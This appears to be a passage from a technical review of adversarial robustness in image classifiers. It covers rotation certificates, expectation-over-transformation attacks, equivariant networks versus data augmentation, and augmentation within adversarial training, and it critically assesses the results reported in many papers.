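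For rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.4% of ImageNet images. On unattacked ImageNet images, their certified network was 46.2% accurate, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the rotation attacks they ran, the certified ImageNet network scored 37.8% and the ordinary one 37.0%, so the guarantee brought almost no practical gain there. On CIFAR-10, the certified network scored 69.4% under attack, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary one.

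*LipNeXt* (2026) points out that smoothing certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%, and need thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) objects that certificates for rotation cover only a transformation chosen in advance. Its method instead uses the 500 nearest training examples to estimate how images naturally vary, which would be difficult with a small training set. The method doesn't certify a stated range of angles.

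### Rotating an image to disrupt a pixel attack

A defender can also rotate incoming images to try to disrupt a pixel attack, because the attacker tunes each change to a particular position and rotation moves and blends the pixels. In *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples* (Thang and Matsui, 2019), the attack made a small network classify ten handwritten 1s as 8s, each with at least 95% confidence. After rotations of 10 to 38 degrees, the network gave the digit 1 a probability of more than 90% for nine of the images and 48.7% for the tenth. Rotation also corrected at least some of a second set of ten images, in which 6s had been altered so that the network classified them as 9s.

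This is weak evidence that rotation works as a defence. Thang and Matsui chose a separate angle for each image by checking which one restored the correct digit, which a defender would not know. The attacker also did not know that a rotation would follow.

An attacker who expects the rotation can include it in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this expectation over transformation. At each step, the attack draws several random transformations t, calculates the gradient through each one and follows the average:

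$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each to make a network give a randomly chosen wrong answer, and tested each one under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, shift, rescaling, brightness and noise. The network gave the chosen wrong answer 96.4% of the time and the correct answer 0.9% of the time. It classified the unaltered photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations. An attacker generally has to make larger pixel changes when the range of transformations is wider, so random rotation can make an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

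If the defender picks one of the eight flips and quarter turns at random, the attacker can calculate the exact average gradient by computing one gradient for each. Augmentation also weakens this defence, because an attack on a nearly invariant network usually still works after a flip or quarter turn.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used the averaging method against a published defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, and reduced its accuracy to 0%. When a defence uses an operation with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can run the real operation but calculate the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. *DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG compression and BaRT, a defence that combines many random transformations, against attacks that took them into account. With a budget of 4/255, robust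 accuracy fell close to zero on all four networks.

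## Is it better to build the symmetry into the network?

A network can be designed to give exactly the same prediction for an image and its rotated or mirrored copies, which augmentation only approximates. Building in the symmetry often improves accuracy a little when labels are few, but augmentation usually gives most of the same gain, and in some simple models all of it. There is only weak evidence that built-in symmetry also protects against pixel attacks.

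### One filter at four orientations

At each position in an image, a convolutional layer multiplies a small filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. The layer uses the same filter everywhere, so when the image shifts, the map of responses shifts with it. Rotating the image is not guaranteed to rotate the map in the same way, so an ordinary network that has learned a filter for vertical edges must learn another for horizontal ones.

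A group-equivariant convolution, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, reuses each filter at several orientations. For quarter turns, the software makes four copies of the filter:

```
unchanged     90° right     180°          90° left
 1 -1          1  1         -1  1         -1 -1
 1 -1         -1 -1         -1  1          1  1
```

The first copy responds most strongly where the image is bright on the left and dark on the right. Take a patch of four pixels with 9 and 2 in the top row and 8 and 1 in the bottom row. Turning it 90 degrees clockwise puts 8 and 9 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. The responses are:

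| Filter copy | Original patch | Turned patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | −2 |
| 90° right | 2 | 14 |
| 180° | −14 | 2 |
| 90° left | −2 | −14 |

Turning the patch moves every response down one row, and the last goes to the top. The layer is therefore equivariant.

Later layers receive four maps F(v, s), one for each orientation s. Their filters ψ have separate weights for each map, and the response at position u and orientation r is

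$$F'(u,r)=\sum_{s}\sum_{v}F(v,s)\,\psi\big(r^{-1}(v-u),\,r^{-1}s\big).$$

The software applies a filter at the next orientation by rotating the filter's weights 90 degrees and moving each set of weights to the next map. Keeping the maps separate lets the network recognise combinations, such as a corner where a left edge meets a top edge.

At the end, the network pools its features by taking their maximum or average over all positions and all four orientations. Turning the image only rearranges the features, so the pooled value and the prediction are invariant. In the example, the maximum is 14 for both patches. An average is useful only after a nonlinear step, because the four raw responses always add up to zero. If the network first replaces negative responses with zero, the average is 4 for both patches.

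Adding flips gives eight orientations and makes the network invariant to all of D4. Chen and colleagues built such a network as a reference point in their pathology study, because averaging its predictions over the eight versions of an image should add almost nothing.

Sharing filters also reduces the number of weights. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, used the 24 rotations of a cube to build a network for three-dimensional fluid flow. It had 246,368 weights, compared with 1,791,238 for the ordinary version. Training still took about as long, because each equivariant operation requires more computation.

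### What symmetry is worth in a linear model

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated exactly how much invariance reduces error. They split a predictor f into its orbit average and a remainder f⊥, which averages to zero over every orbit. If the true function is invariant and all versions of an image are equally likely, replacing f with its orbit average reduces the expected squared error by

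$$\mathbb{E}\big[f^{\perp}(X)^2\big].$$

The remainder is uncorrelated with anything invariant, so it can only add error. Averaging therefore always helps unless f is already invariant.

For a linear model with d weights, fitted by least squares to n examples with normally distributed inputs, the expected reduction is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d-r_{\mathrm{inv}}}{n-d-1}\qquad\text{when } n>d+1.$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and r_inv is the number of weights that remain free under the symmetry. In the earlier example of an 8 by 8 image, d is 64 and r_inv is 10 under D4. With 100 labels, averaging reduces the error by (54/35)σ², or about 1.54σ².

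When there are fewer labels than weights, averaging helps even if the labels contain no noise. With 32 labels, it reduces the expected error from 50% to 29% of the variance of the true values.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, describes this theorem as separating equivariant models from augmented ones. In fact, it compares an ordinary fit with its own orbit average, which anyone can compute at test time. Augmentation changes the fit itself. Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026), in *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, prove that least squares trained on a suitable set of rotated copies gives exactly the same model as least squares with the symmetry built in. The same argument applies to D4 if training uses all eight versions of every image. For the 8 by 8 image with 100 labels, the expected errors beyond the unavoidable noise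 are:

| Method | Error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.83 |
| Ordinary least squares, averaged over eight versions at test time | 0.29 |
| Least squares trained on all eight versions | 0.11 |
| Least squares with the symmetry built in | 0.11 |

Augmentation and a built-in symmetry give the same result here, and both do better than averaging an ordinary fit. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because training also changes their features.

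### A measurement on a two-dimensional task

Adly measured the saving for small neural networks on a task with a known symmetry. Each input is a point in a ring at angle θ, and its label is 1 if cos(nθ) is positive and 0 otherwise. The labels form a pattern of n petals, which looks the same after a turn of 360/n degrees. Adly used patterns with 1 to 12 petals and flipped 5% of the labels.

The ordinary network had 1,185 weights. The invariant model ran the same network on all n rotated copies of a point and averaged the scores. For each model, Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. With 12 petals, the invariant model needed 400 points and the ordinary network needed 6,400.

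More petals also make the task harder, so Adly studied the ratio of the two training-set sizes. The exchange rate β is the slope in

$$\log_2\frac{N_{\mathrm{ordinary}}}{N_{\mathrm{invariant}}}=\beta\log_2 n+\text{constant}.$$

If the rate is 1, as theory predicts for some simpler models, doubling the number of rotations in the symmetry group doubles the saving. Adly estimated the rate at 1.28, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05, but that interval leaves out the variation between training runs. A separate set of runs that included this variation gave an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, so the true rate could be zero.

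Other checks weaken the estimate. The main experiment only tried training sets from 50 to 6,400 in size, each twice as large as the last. A finer set of sizes gave a rate of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. In the repeat runs, the rate fell from about 0.96 to 0.14 when the target accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. Adly chose the measure after seeing the data and calls the study exploratory.

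The study also compared the invariant model with augmentation, and the result depended on how the augmented network was tested. These are the numbers of training points needed in the repeat runs, where a dash means that no size was enough:

| Petals | Invariant model | Augmentation, one copy at test time | Augmentation, averaged at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
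| 4 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | – | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | – | 1,600 |

The first and last models match exactly because they perform the same calculation. Adly's augmented network averaged its scores over all the copies before calculating the training loss, as the invariant model does.

This also helps explain why the network failed on single copies. Suppose a point's true label is 1, which the network predicts when the score is positive, and its three copies score 5, −3 and 1. The average is 1, so the point counts as correct in the training loss, even though the network would misclassify the second copy alone. Standard augmentation would penalise that mistake because it calculates a separate loss for each copy. A network trained that way could therefore perform much better on single copies than the table suggests.

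The exact match holds only for models that average their final scores. A group-equivariant convolutional network also constrains its internal features, and averaging an ordinary network's scores does not impose that constraint.

### Building in the wrong symmetry

Adly also built a model with a misaligned symmetry. It averaged over the same number of copies but spaced them at 0.7 times the correct angle, so it mixed together points with different labels. Its exchange rate was 1.97 lower than the correct model's, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26.

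Adly's abstract describes the misaligned symmetry as worse than no symmetry at all, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the comparison with the correct symmetry. The misaligned model's estimated exchange rate against the ordinary network was −0.77, with an interval from −1.93 to 1.48. This interval includes zero, unlike the one for the comparison with the correct symmetry.

A wrong symmetry is harder to correct when it is part of the architecture, because the user can no longer limit the angles or lower the augmentation probability. As a compromise, Elesedy and Zaidi suggest penalising the part of each layer's weights that breaks the symmetry. The network could then depart from the symmetry if there were enough evidence against it in the data, but they did not test this.

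### Arbitrary angles and missing orientations

Training can easily include all eight rotations and flips in D4, but exact invariance to arbitrary angles is much harder to learn from rotated copies. Klintebäck and colleagues fitted polynomials to the energy of three particles, which stays the same when all three rotate together. With T random rotations, the remaining asymmetry shrank roughly as 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold took about 100 times as many rotations.

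A carefully chosen set of rotations removes the asymmetry completely. For rotation in a plane, the set needs only one more evenly spaced angle than the polynomial's degree. In three dimensions, the published sets contain 300 rotations for degree 9 and 12,648 for degree 21. The minimum number of rotations grows at least as fast as the cube of the degree.

*On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) found that augmented networks still broke the symmetry by about 0.01, roughly 10,000 times as much as equivariant ones. That could be serious in a long physical simulation, where a small asymmetry can build up over millions of time steps, but harmless in an image classifier, which only has to choose the right class. Tahmasebi and colleagues also showed that a modest number of transformations can provide most of the reduction in average error.

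Building in the symmetry has a clearer advantage when the training data cover only some angles and are not augmented. Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how objects move, using orientations within a 90-degree range. The equivariant network's error was the same at every angle. An ordinary network's error at the worst unfamiliar orientation was typically 12.7 times its error at familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17.2 times in three.

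Augmentation over all orientations reduced that ratio to 1.06–1.46. In a similar experiment, *Certified World Models* (2026) reports that augmentation reduced the ratio of error outside the training range to error inside it from 1.84–2.75 to 0.93–1.02. Augmentation can therefore supply most of the missing orientations, provided the user knows that the symmetry holds, which the designer of an equivariant network must also know.

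A network's error can be the same at all angles and still be high. In three dimensions, the equivariant network's error was about 0.43, where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing moves. Wang also found no advantage for the equivariant network at the angles included in training.

McConkey and colleagues compared the two approaches on turbulence, which contains eddies in many orientations but does not cover them equally. Their networks reconstructed detailed flow from coarse measurements, using 1,500 training samples from the middle of a channel:

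| Network | Error on the same flow | Error on a less symmetric flow | Departure from symmetry on the same flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0019 | 0.0061 | 0.0034 |
| Ordinary, augmented | 0.0017 | 0.0056 | 0.0020 |
| Equivariant | 0.0016 | 0.0055 | 0.000015 |

The equivariant network followed the symmetry over 100 times more closely than the augmented one, but its predictions were only slightly better. McConkey and colleagues argue that its advantage grows on unfamiliar flows, but the published errors show the same gap of 0.0001 on familiar and unfamiliar flows. They recommend an equivariant design when data are scarce, but also cite work by Johann Brehmer and colleagues, who found that augmentation can perform as well with enough data and training.

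### Results on photographs

Equivariant networks have a larger lead in some image experiments. *GC-LIF* (2026) tested networks on images at all four quarter turns. On CIFAR-10, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing, an equivariant convolutional network trained without rotations was more accurate than an ordinary one trained with them. Its average accuracy was also higher on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but the difference was less certain. Augmentation still raised the ordinary network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46.6% to 73.5% in the test with all eight D4 versions.

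Building in the symmetry may also avoid some of the harm that training with wide rotations does to accuracy on upright photographs. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Training with rotations of up to 180 degrees either way lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. The equivariant version scored between 88.44% and 88.58%, whatever range of rotations it was trained with.

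None of these image results involves only a few dozen labels. At that scale, pretraining usually matters more, and the weights of an ordinary pretrained model do not fit directly into an equivariant architecture. Averaging the pretrained model's predictions at test time, as in the pathology study, needs no new weights but takes eight runs of the model per image.

### Does equivariance stop pixel attacks?

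In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang and colleagues report that equivariant networks resist pixel attacks without adversarial training. Their strongest example is a ten-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter turns. The table compares its CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, with that of an adversarially trained ordinary network:

| Budget ε | Equivariant, FGSM | Equivariant, PGD | Adversarially trained, PGD |
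|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.01 | 64.96 | 67.0 |
| 0.03 | 67.09 | 52.37 | 54.0 |
| 0.05 | 60.23 | 37.80 | 42.1 |
| 0.10 | 44.93 | 12.46 | not given |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is close to the standard 8/255. At that budget, PGD reduces the accuracy of most ordinary networks to almost zero. A network that kept 52% accuracy through its design alone would be very unusual, so the claim needs a demanding test.

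Wang and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, so AutoAttack might succeed on images where these attacks failed. The results for the fully equivariant network also omit its clean accuracy, so it is unclear how many of its errors the attacks caused.

The theory does not explain such a large effect either. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the gap between two class scores has the same norm on an image and its rotated copies. But that norm could still be large, so the network could be equally easy to fool on all of them.

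They also argue that equivariance makes the gradient steadier along the orbit, but acknowledge that it does not limit changes in other directions. With four rotations, the orbit is four separate images, so no small pixel change moves along it. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect protection against pixel attacks.

Some of the improvement may come from other features of the architecture. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues added branches to an ordinary network and attacked it using PGD with a budget of 0.01. Accuracy under attack rose from 2.49% to 24.72% with a branch equivariant to rotation, and to 21.34% with one equivariant to changes of scale. Their theorem does not cover the scale branch, because rescaling an image does not preserve gradient norms, yet that branch helped almost as much.

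The benefit was also inconsistent on damaged photographs. On CIFAR-10-C, with a budget of 0.01, the ordinary network's average accuracy was 7.28%. The network with a rotation branch scored 13.59%, but the other three equivariant variants scored about 3%. One of those three, which combined rotation and scale branches, had been the most robust of the five networks on undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs.

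Protection against spatial attacks is better supported. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. If a network is exactly invariant to quarter turns, a quarter turn alone cannot change its prediction. The network can still fail at 20 degrees, however, so this guarantee does not cover the rotations of up to 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues used.

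Kamath and colleagues found that wider rotations make equivariant networks easier to fool, too. The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, because an equivariant network could start out more robust than an ordinary one and still lose robustness as the rotations widen.

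## Does geometric augmentation help inside adversarial training?

Shifting the training images by a few pixels helps a lot, and most adversarial training already includes random shifts and left-right flips. Small rotations probably help a little, but Kamath and colleagues found that rotations of up to 180 degrees lower robust accuracy. Until 2021, it was unclear whether any stronger augmentation could improve on flips and shifts. The highest robust accuracies now come from adding millions of artificial images.

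### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually improves or levels off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training often makes a network worse if it continues too long. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They divided the learning rate by ten after 100 passes and again after 150.

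Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, even though robust accuracy on the training images was still rising. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline.

The same thing happened on other datasets. These are robust accuracies in per cent under L∞ attacks:

| Data | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
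|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The ImageNet figures are less certain, because Rice and colleagues continued training a published model and its accuracy varied widely from pass to pass. The fall was smaller under L2 attacks on the other three datasets, between 1.2 and 5.7 percentage points. Robust overfitting also occurred with TRADES. Neither gentler learning-rate schedules nor larger networks prevented it, although larger networks were more robust overall.

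The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for this purpose. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best version chosen using the test images. With early stopping, plain PGD training did as well as TRADES and other newer methods.

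Early stopping is harder with few labels. A thousand validation images may be more than the whole labelled set, and a much smaller validation set gives imprecise results. An augmentation that prevents robust overfitting would therefore be especially useful for small datasets.

### Flips and shifts as the baseline

The usual augmentation for CIFAR-10 shifts each image at random and flips half of the images left to right. To shift an image, the software adds a 4-pixel border on each side and cuts out a random 32 by 32 square, which gives 81 possible positions.

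Rice and colleagues tested whether Cutout or Mixup could replace early stopping. After full training, the ResNet-18 had 51.2% robust accuracy with Cutout and 50.9% with Mixup, below the 53.1% from early stopping. Weak settings of either augmentation did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong settings kept the network from fitting the training images well. Combining them with early stopping helped little, giving at best 53.3% with Cutout and 53.7% with Mixup. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 photographs labelled by another classifier, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

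Other groups also failed to gain from stronger augmentation, so flips and shifts with early stopping became the standard baseline. Because that baseline already included geometric augmentation, these results do not show that geometric augmentation is useless. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 42.27% with no augmentation and 53.66% with random shifts. The paper describes this baseline augmentation only as padding and cropping, so the gain of 11 percentage points does not measure the effect of flips.

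### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi and colleagues found that stronger augmentation does help when combined with weight averaging. During training, the software keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

They usually set τ to 0.999, so the weights from 1,000 steps ago still have about 37% as much influence on the average as the latest weights. With batches of 512 images, 1,000 steps is about ten passes through CIFAR-10. They use the averaged weights on test images.

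Averaging works somewhat like a vote between versions of the network. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one training run, with robust accuracies of 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%. Despite these similar scores, each version made an average of 888 errors on the 10,000 test images that neither of the others made. Averaging can cancel some of these errors, but robust overfitting limits the benefit by making the later versions in the average worse. An augmentation that keeps later versions accurate makes averaging more effective, even if it does not improve any single version.

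CutMix did this best. Without weight averaging, robust accuracy with CutMix peaked at about the same level as with random shifts, but did not decline afterwards. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255, all with weight averaging. In names such as WRN-28-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second its width.

| Data and network | Baseline | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.52 | 52.28 |
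| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 57.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 57.17 | 60.07 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 30.62 | 33.24 |
| House numbers, WRN-28-10 | 56.83 | 57.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 21.83 | 23.83 |

Rebuffi and colleagues expected a smaller gain on images of house numbers because these often contain several digits, and pasting in part of another image can confuse the label. The test combined AutoAttack with another attack, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain the gains.

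Methods that cover or replace part of the picture, such as CutMix and Cutout, did better than Mixup, which gained only 0.91 points on WRN-28-10. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending two pictures destroys fine detail everywhere, whereas pasting leaves it intact within each piece. If this is right, flips and whole-pixel shifts should be safe because they preserve detail exactly, but rotating by arbitrary angles might do some harm by blurring the picture. They did not test rotation or flips separately in their main comparison.

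Weight averaging also reduced the benefit of random shifts. The averaged WRN-28-10 had 49.74% robust accuracy without augmentation, and shifts added 4.7 points, compared with 11.4 without averaging. Averaging and shifting apparently remove some of the same overfitting.

### How hard is a rotated image?

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, as their title suggests. They separated the hardness of an augmentation from its diversity. To measure hardness, they took a network M that had gone through adversarial training without augmentation, and compared its robust accuracy on the original test images D and on transformed ones D′:

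$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on } D}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on } D'}.$$

The network had 46.93% robust accuracy on the original images. If a transformation lowers this to 30%, its hardness is 1.56. Li and Spratling chose seven levels of hardness and found the strength of each transformation that roughly matched them:

| Hardness | Robust accuracy on transformed images | Rotation | Sideways shift |
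|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 45% | 3° | 1 pixel |
| 1.17 | 40% | 7° | 3 pixels |
| 1.34 | 35% | 12° | 4 pixels |
| 1.56 | 30% | 15° | 6 pixels |
| 1.87 | 25% | 19° | 7 pixels |
| 2.34 | 20% | 23° | 9 pixels |
| 3.12 | 15% | 31° | 11 pixels |

They then trained a small network, WRN-34-1, applying one transformation at a time, at a fixed strength, to half the images. As hardness increased, robust overfitting generally became milder. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose at first, often while clean accuracy was already falling, and beyond a certain hardness both fell. They argue that moderately hard images prevent overfitting, but that the network cannot fit very hard ones.

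This may explain why Kamath and colleagues saw such large losses. A range of 180 degrees is far beyond the hardest level in the table, so most of the images would be very hard for a network trained on upright photographs. But Li and Spratling did not test such wide angles.

Shifts were an exception to the general pattern. A fixed shift of 4 pixels gave about the same final robust accuracy as no augmentation, although other distances helped. Li and Spratling suggest that once the object is off-centre, shifting it further mostly widens the black border. They acknowledge that their measure of hardness does not capture this well.

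### Why a range of angles is better than one

Li and Spratling varied diversity in three ways while keeping hardness roughly the same. They increased the number of different transformations, the number of places where a transformation could act, or the range of its strength. Choosing from more transformations, up to ten, raised both clean and robust accuracy. Letting Cutout blank out different parts of the picture instead of the same part every time also helped.

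Rotation at a fixed strength has little variety, since an image can turn 15 degrees only left or right. The researchers therefore compared a fixed angle of 15 degrees with increasingly wide ranges, the widest being 3 to 31 degrees. Wider ranges clearly reduced robust overfitting and raised robust accuracy. Widening the range of strengths for shears and shifts did not significantly raise robust accuracy, though it usually improved clean accuracy.

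This supports drawing rotation angles at random within a moderate range. It does not show that rotation improves on the usual baseline, because rotation was the only augmentation in these runs. The earlier result from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* is a reason for caution, because removing rotations, shears and shifts from a larger mixture slightly raised robust accuracy.

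### Cropshift and a combined scheme

Li and Spratling designed Cropshift, a more varied version of random shifting. At strength 8, it removes a total of eight rows and columns, divided at random between the four edges, and places the remaining rectangle somewhere in an empty frame. In ordinary padding and cropping, the cut determines the shift, so a picture that loses its left edge always moves left, whereas Cropshift can move it in either direction.

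Their combined scheme, IDBH, may flip the image left to right, then applies Cropshift, then one colour or shape change, and finally may blank out a random rectangle. They tried up to 80 settings for each dataset and network and chose the one with the highest robust accuracy.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging. AutoAugment is a mixture of colour and geometric changes that an automatic search selected for ordinary training. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255.

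| Augmentation | Clean, best version | Robust, best version | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and shifts | 82.50 | 48.21 | 42.46 |
| With Cutout | 83.35 | 49.18 | 47.75 |
| With CutMix | 82.47 | 49.73 | 48.09 |
| With AutoAugment and Cutout | 83.41 | 49.15 | 48.71 |
| With TrivialAugment and Cutout | 81.68 | 48.83 | 48.62 |
| IDBH, strong version | 83.96 | 50.74 | 49.99 |

IDBH was more accurate at the end of training than the baseline was with early stopping. Replacing Cropshift with ordinary padding and cropping lowered the best robust accuracy only to 50.15%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the scheme. A weaker version of IDBH reached 51.73% with weight averaging, which suggests that IDBH and weight averaging work well together.

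The AutoAugment results also show that a weak attack can overstate robustness. An earlier study that tested with PGD reported a large gain in robustness from AutoAugment. Li and Spratling reproduced that gain under PGD, but under the stronger AutoAttack, AutoAugment's final score was only half a point above the early-stopped baseline.

The same mixture of augmentations can help one network and harm another. On WRN-34-1, AutoAugment lowered the best robust accuracy from 45.11% to 42.62%, and TrivialAugment to 42.06%. IDBH raised it to 46.15% after a separate search, which chose weaker cropping and no blanking. IDBH may remove the need for validation images to decide when to stop training, but choosing among 80 settings also needs labelled images.

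For CIFAR-10, the search selected a version of IDBH that rotates one image in eight by 1 to 10 degrees. For house numbers, it selected one that rotates 30% of images by up to 30 degrees, and robust accuracy rose from 47.48% with no augmentation to 54.56%. The stronger rotation is consistent with the data, because house numbers appear at various angles. But the search chose between two packages of colour and shape changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of rotation.

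Flips were tested even less. Li and Spratling flipped half of the CIFAR-10 images by convention, but did not flip house numbers because a mirrored digit may no longer be a digit. Neither they nor Rebuffi and colleagues, in their main comparison, measured how much flips contribute to robust accuracy.

### Attacking all the rotated copies at once

Augmented adversarial training normally transforms an image and then looks for a pixel change that fools the network on that one copy. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, instead looked for a single change that does as much harm as possible across several copies:

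$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \sum_{T} L(\theta, T(x+\delta), y).$$

Each transformation T is a crop or a rotation. The network also averages its predictions over the same transformed copies at test time. The attack resembles expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences, but here it is part of training.

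With crops, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 95.7% on handwritten digits, and from 92.75% to 93.85% on a simplified version of ImageNet. The gain on CIFAR-10 is less clear. Yao and colleagues report 3.7 percentage points in their summary, but their results show an increase from 49.7% to 54.4%, and another baseline run scored only 47.4%.

To find out where the gain came from, Yao and colleagues trained a digit network on separate attacks for each of nine crops, but still averaged its predictions at test time. It scored 93.4%, almost the same as ordinary adversarial training. They suggest that separate attacks push the weights in conflicting directions. Averaging at test time also seems to matter less than the training, since individual copies on CIFAR-10 scored between 52.6% and 54.1%, and their average scored 54.4%.

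Small rotations worked about as well as crops. For CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues used evenly spaced angles of up to 4 degrees and compared them with a baseline that had 47.3% robust and 87.3% clean accuracy:

| Rotated copies | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 54.4% | 86.8% |
| 8 | 53.8% | 87.8% |

Rotations of up to 30 degrees had little effect, perhaps because the network was too small to learn the additional features. On handwritten digits, nine rotated copies gave the best result of any single transformation, at 96.1%.

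These gains need to be tested against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, which did not exist when they were reported. With 20 PGD steps instead of seven, the CIFAR-10 network trained with crops scored 50.3%, still above the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every step of the attack must process all the copies.

### Results with a few hundred labels

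Yao and colleagues are among the few to have varied the number of training images. They used the version with crops. These are robust accuracies in per cent under PGD:

| Training images | Digits, standard | Digits, all copies attacked | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, all copies attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 35.0 | 68.2 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| 3,000 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 21.4 | 27.2 |
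| 10,000 | 86.7 | 93.7 | 33.1 | 37.2 |
| 30,000 | 88.0 | 95.6 | 45.3 | 47.8 |
| Full set | 93.2 | 95.7 | 47.4 | 54.5 |

For digits, the new method gave slightly higher robust accuracy with 3,000 images than the standard method did with 30,000. On CIFAR-10 with 3,000 images, switching to the new method helped about as much as doubling the data. With only 300 CIFAR-10 images, neither method did much better than guessing at random among the ten classes.

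The small-set results on CIFAR-10 need replication. Yao and colleagues report 43% clean accuracy after adversarial training on 300 photographs, which is surprisingly high. Geiping and colleagues' networks reached only about 27% with 1,000 photographs from CINIC-10, a somewhat different dataset. The CIFAR-10 experiment also does not show whether rotations would help as much as crops when labels are scarce.

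### Combining augmentations in recent work

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* compared training on CutMix images alone with a scheme that trains on both CutMix copies and copies with simple augmentations. Robust accuracy was 49.24% with CutMix alone and 51.99% with both. This fits Li and Spratling's finding that variety helps, though the scheme changes more than the choice of images.

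In *The Power of Many*, Wang and colleagues combined augmentations without running a new attack at every training step. They trained a network to generate pixel changes that fool a classifier, and reset the classifier's weights at random after each pass so that the changes would not depend on one set of weights. They then applied these changes and other augmentations to the training images.

Adding the generated changes to RandAugment, with soft labels in both cases, raised PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22.11% to 33.61%. With AugMix and Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the picture, PGD accuracy reached 48.83% and clean accuracy was 92.29%. Training took about seven hours, compared with almost eleven for PGD training.

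A serious problem with the evaluation is that the PGD-trained network scored 48.95% under FGSM but 68.00% under PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. Wang and colleagues attribute the high PGD score to training on the same attack, but that does not explain why a single step did so much more damage than ten. Without results from AutoAttack, these experiments cannot establish that combining augmentations comes close to adversarial training. They also do not separate the effect of RandAugment's rotations from that of its other changes.

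### Generated images and the current records

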